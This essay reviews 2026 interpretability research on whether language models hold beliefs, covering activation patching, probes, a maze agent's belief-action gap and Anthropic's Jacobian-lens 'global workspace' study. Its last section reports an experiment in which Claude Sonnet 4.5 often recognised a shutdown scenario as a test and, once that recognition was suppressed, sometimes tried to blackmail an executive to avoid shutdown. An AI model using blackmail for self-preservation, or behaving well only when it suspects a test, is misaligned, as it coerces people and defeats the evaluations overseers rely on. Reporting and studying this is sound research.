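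Even if we knew exactly how a model tracks Carla's beliefs, we wouldn't know what the model itself believes. People watching *Othello* know that Othello thinks his wife has been unfaithful, without thinking so themselves. Inside a network, tracking a belief and holding it may be hard to tell apart. *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot*, published on a personal website, reports that three open models keep a value such as "blue" in the same kind of state whether the question is about what someone believes or what is true. Moving the state from one kind of question to the other carried the answer with it 87–95% of the way. A separate part of the network selects which value to read. If this is right, we can't tell just from finding a state that encodes "blue" whether the model takes something to be blue or takes somebody else to think so. We also have to know how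 the rest of the network uses the state.

### Paris or New York?

Researchers can study what guides a model's own answers by giving it a reason to doubt something it knows. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) did this in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*. One of their prompts cites the BBC as a source for the claim that France's capital is New York, then asks the model to name the capital. The model reasoned in writing before giving each final answer.

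They wanted to know which answer was stronger inside the network while it reasoned. They took the activations for one token at one layer, put them in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and let the model continue. If it mentioned Paris, they counted those activations as encoding Paris. They repeated this across many layers and tokens, and compared the answers by subtraction:

*D* = (share of places that encode Paris) − (share that encode New York).

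If Paris turns up in 50% of places and New York in 20%, *D* is 0.3. These were the median values for 300 factual questions, where a positive number means that the true answer was stronger:

| What the prompt adds to the question | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| The false answer, in an unrelated sentence | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false answer, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
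| The false answer, from an encyclopedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The false answer, with an instruction to trust the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

The false answer gained much more strength when the prompt asserted it than when the prompt merely mentioned it. *D* was also typically positive when the model gave the true answer and negative when it gave the false one.

To test for a causal link, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues intervened while the model was reasoning, repeatedly adding activations that encoded the answer it hadn't chosen. They used the factual questions and puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. They counted an intervention as successful if it moved the gap between the two answers' scores in the intended direction, even if the model's answer stayed the same. By this measure, the intervention succeeded between 66.7% and 85.4% of the time, depending on the model, the task and the answer they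 strengthened. For example, if the score for Paris started far ahead and its lead shrank slightly, that counted as a success even though the model still answered "Paris".

They compare these rates with 50%, the rate for an intervention that moves the gap up or down at random. I think the right baseline may be higher, because they always strengthened the answer the model had rejected. Anything that made the model less confident would also tend to move the gap in the intended direction. A fairer comparison would add equally large activations that encode something irrelevant, such as a type of cheese.

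It is also unclear whether *D* measures belief. When the prompt tells Gemma to treat the user as authoritative, the network represents New York more strongly and Gemma tends to go along with that answer. A person who followed the same instruction in a quiz would accept New York as the capital for the quiz without believing it. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues deliberately define beliefs by how they guide behaviour, and on that definition the difference between acceptance and belief may not matter. It would matter for predicting what Gemma will say once the instruction is gone.

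In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) looked for states that meet Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions for something like a belief. In large models, probes were good at separating true statements from false ones, and pushing the activations along the probes' directions reliably changed later behaviour. The directions also worked across subjects when the probes were trained on varied data. The results were most encouraging in attention heads, the "heads" of the title. However, coherence, the condition that most distinguishes a belief from a general sense that some words go together, was only moderate. Mendozza and Søgaard say that the results fit some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism, so a critic with a more demanding account could accept all the results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

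### Walking into a wall

A model might have the right information but act as if it didn't. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied GPT-OSS 20B in a small maze drawn in text. The model has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At every step it sees the whole maze, reasons in writing and moves left, right, up or down.

Before the model reasoned, probes decoded with 100% accuracy whether it held the key and whether the door was open. They identified its exact square only 34.8% of the time, but were within one step of it 95.5% of the time. After the model reasoned, all of these figures were lower, with the exact square identified only 13.1% of the time.

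Okcu and colleagues then asked how well the model's moves fitted this information. They define the **belief–action gap** as

*R* = (expected value of the best move) − (expected value of the move it made),

with both values worked out from the probes' estimate of the model's situation. For example, suppose the probes give an 80% chance that the model is in a corridor and a 20% chance that it is at a junction. Moving up is worth 1 in the corridor and 0 at the junction, while moving right is worth 0.25 in the corridor and 1 at the junction. The expected value of moving up is 0.8, and that of moving right is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4. If the model moves right, the gap is 0.4.

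Across 3,194 moves, the average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, even though the model's position had become harder to read from its activations. So reasoning seems to have improved the moves without giving the model a more precise representation of its position.

I wouldn't put much weight on the exact size of the gap. To calculate it, the researchers had to infer the model's values from its moves, and those inferred values predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for guessing. Smith and colleagues describe this difficulty of inferring both beliefs and aims from the same behaviour.

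Better evidence for a gap comes from asking the model directly. In three cases the researchers describe, it correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and still chose to move into it. They also tracked which move the model favoured as it reasoned, and found 161 switches from a good move to a bad one. In 66 of these, the model still answered all six questions about its current situation correctly. They asked these questions in separate runs, so the right answers may not have been active while the model was choosing. But the model could get the information from the same maze, so the bad moves weren't due to a lack of it.

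The written reasoning had a much clearer effect on the moves. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model the start of its reasoning about a different position, it favoured the move that belonged to that reasoning, with an average probability of at least 0.6. They also added a single sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct. The model always switched to that choice when it had given its original move a probability below 0.7. Even when that probability was at least 0.95, it switched 62.5% of the time, while a neutral sentence changed its preference in only 9.6% of cases.

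Editing the activations had far less effect. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing all the activations at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning worked at most 20.8% of the time.

This is weak evidence that the model's words guide its moves and its inner states don't. The researchers chose the place they edited because it encodes how decided the model is, not where the walls are, so they never tested whether changing the model's information about a wall would change its move. They acknowledge that the model may still use that information. The comparison with text is also uneven, since the added sentence told the model which move to make.

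Many AI agents keep their memories, plans and rules as text. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (Jia, 2026) tests whether this text controls what they do. Jia changes a relevant record and checks whether the agent's action changes to match, then changes an irrelevant detail and checks whether the action stays the same. If the agent's actions pass both tests, they are "bound" to the record.

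In one of Jia's experiments, two models chose among six actions. With only the relevant record in the prompt, they always chose correctly. Without it, they were right at most 20.8% of the time, and with a record from some other event they were almost never right. This isn't very surprising, since the relevant record more or less named the right action. Jia also used 300 reports of real software problems, where the model had to find the file that needed fixing. A score for binding improved predictions of whether the model would find the file from 0.873 to 0.935, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

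These experiments support explanations such as "it cancelled the order because its notes said that the budget was spent". That explanation is causal, but the cause it mentions is in the notes, which anyone can read and change. It doesn't specify what the model did with the notes. Jia says that the experiments don't identify a mechanism inside the network or a psychological state.

### The animal that spins webs

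The most extensive recent work on how models use concepts comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) first looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so.

They call their method the Jacobian lens. Leaving out a rescaling step, it gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

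scores = *W* *J* **h**.

Here **h** is the list of activations at some layer. The matrix *J* describes how a small change at that layer alters the last layer, at the same token or a later one, on average over 1,000 texts. The model uses the matrix *W* to turn its last layer into scores for tokens. If "spider" gets a high score, activations like these generally make the model more likely to say "spider" at some point. Averaging filters out effects peculiar to one text.

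When researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" scored highly in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

Swapping the animals took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model identified the animal first and then used it to find the number. If the "spider" direction worked only because it contained a bit of "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth. Across 50 questions of this kind, swaps like the animal one produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

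A concept should be useful for answering more than one question. The researchers took prompts about France's capital, language and continent and made the same swap in each, from "France" to "China". The model answered as if each prompt had been about China. If one state contributes to all these answers, it is a common cause of the kind that Evans and Davies required. But in a wider test with countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers, perhaps because the model handles small numbers in some way that the lens doesn't detect.

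One experiment used passages in Spanish. "Spanish" scored highly while the model read them, whatever the task was. The researchers then replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's internal state. The model now said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it could still tell when a French sentence had been inserted into the text.

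I think there is no good yes-or-no answer to whether the model thought the passage was in French after the swap. It described the passage as French and drew conclusions from that, but it didn't continue the passage as if it were French. The model must have detected the passage's language in at least two ways, and the swap changed only one. An ordinary belief that a passage is in French would guide both what you say about it and how you continue it. Before the swap, the model's descriptions and continuations agreed, so "it knows that this is Spanish" was a good summary of what the model would do.

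Claude can continue a text so that each line breaks at about the right width, which requires some record of how long the line is. No numbers appear in the lens while it does this. Numbers do appear when someone asks how long the line is, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changes Claude's answer from "46" to "65". The same swap has no effect on where Claude breaks its lines.

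### What "workspace" claims

The word "workspace" comes from global workspace theory, a theory of the human mind. According to the theory, the brain does most of its work in separate, specialised processes that we aren't aware of. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where many processes can read it, and this is the information that we can report and reason with.

Gurnee and colleagues claim that some of a model's representations play a similar role. The model can report these representations, hold them in mind when told to, reason with them and use them for many purposes. Much of its routine work doesn't depend on them, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations at any layer. Their effect on silent reasoning is more surprising than their effect on what the model reports, which is to be expected because the lens picks out whatever the model is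 disposed to say.

In another test, the researchers removed the ten most active of these directions at each token. The model could still judge whether a sentence was grammatical and pick out answers from a text, but in the most severe version its score on questions like the one about the spider fell almost to zero. It did much better on maths problems when it could write out the steps, so Anthropic's summary that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" is too sweeping.

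The researchers don't claim that the model is built like a brain. It has no obviously separate processors competing to put information into the workspace, and information passes through its layers in one direction instead of circulating. The researchers take no position on whether the model has any experiences, and they don't claim to have found the whole workspace. The lens works only for concepts that correspond to a single token, and some skilled processes, possibly including harmful ones, may bypass it.

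*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains comments the researchers invited from outside experts. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, call the finding a landmark. They also point out that a model has no body and no lasting memory of events. Neel Nanda, who had worked on Othello-GPT, repeated some of the experiments on an open model.

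The explanation "it answered 8 because it took the animal to be a spider" can be true even if the model has no workspace in the full sense. The explanation requires only that one state had the right effect on one answer. A workspace matters more when we use the explanation to predict what else the model will do.

### A teabag where the bin used to be

These experiments support different explanations, depending on how widely the model uses a state:

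| What the state does | Example | What we can say | What doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| It carries information, but changing it doesn't affect the task | "Spanish", while Claude continues a Spanish passage | "It registered that the passage was in Spanish" | "It wrote in Spanish because of that state" |
| It guides one task | The colour of a disc in Othello-GPT | "It suggested the move because it took the disc to be white" | That it could use the same information for anything else |
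| It guides several tasks | "France", in questions about its capital, language and continent | "It gave these answers because it took the country to be France" | That the state guides everything the model does about France |

The first row doesn't rule out the explanation "the model wrote in Spanish because the passage was in Spanish". Some other state presumably carried that information, and the some-realiser demand doesn't require anyone to find it.

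Suppose you moved your kitchen bin yesterday, and this morning you drop a teabag on the floor where the bin used to be. You know where the bin is now and would say so if asked, but that knowledge didn't guide what you did. It would be false to say you dropped the teabag there because you thought the bin was there, but that doesn't mean you have no beliefs about the bin.

The same goes for the model that walked into a wall after reporting that the way was blocked. "It moved left because it thought the way was clear" is a poor explanation of the move, but the move alone doesn't show that the model had no belief about the wall. If it walked into walls most of the time, and planned routes through them, its correct reports would start to look like a separate skill, and on the behaviour-only view we would have reason to deny that it believed the wall was there. Someone who makes the distinct-state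 demand would stop attributing the belief to the model if the state that carries the information turned out to guide nothing at all.

If editing a model's activations fails to change its behaviour, that is weaker evidence against the model having a belief than if the model fails to act on the belief. The edit may have been too small or in the wrong place, or the model may have had the same information somewhere else. On the behaviour-only view, a failed edit doesn't count against the belief.

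Even a successful edit that leaves the behaviour unchanged may not refute the explanation. Gurnee and colleagues put Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional company where it could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. It never did so in 180 trials, and in 71% of them it said that the situation was a test. To find out whether it behaved well because it knew it was being tested, the researchers removed the directions for words like "fake" and "scenario". The model then called the situation a test in only 3% of trials and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

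So recognising the test made a difference in some cases. In the other 167 attempts the model still behaved well, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. Its ethical reasoning may have been the reason in the original run too, or it may have taken over only once the idea of a test was gone, just as a process that responds to policy can take over when researchers remove the one that responds to harm. To find out, researchers would have to remove the recognition of the test while holding the ethical reasoning at its original level.
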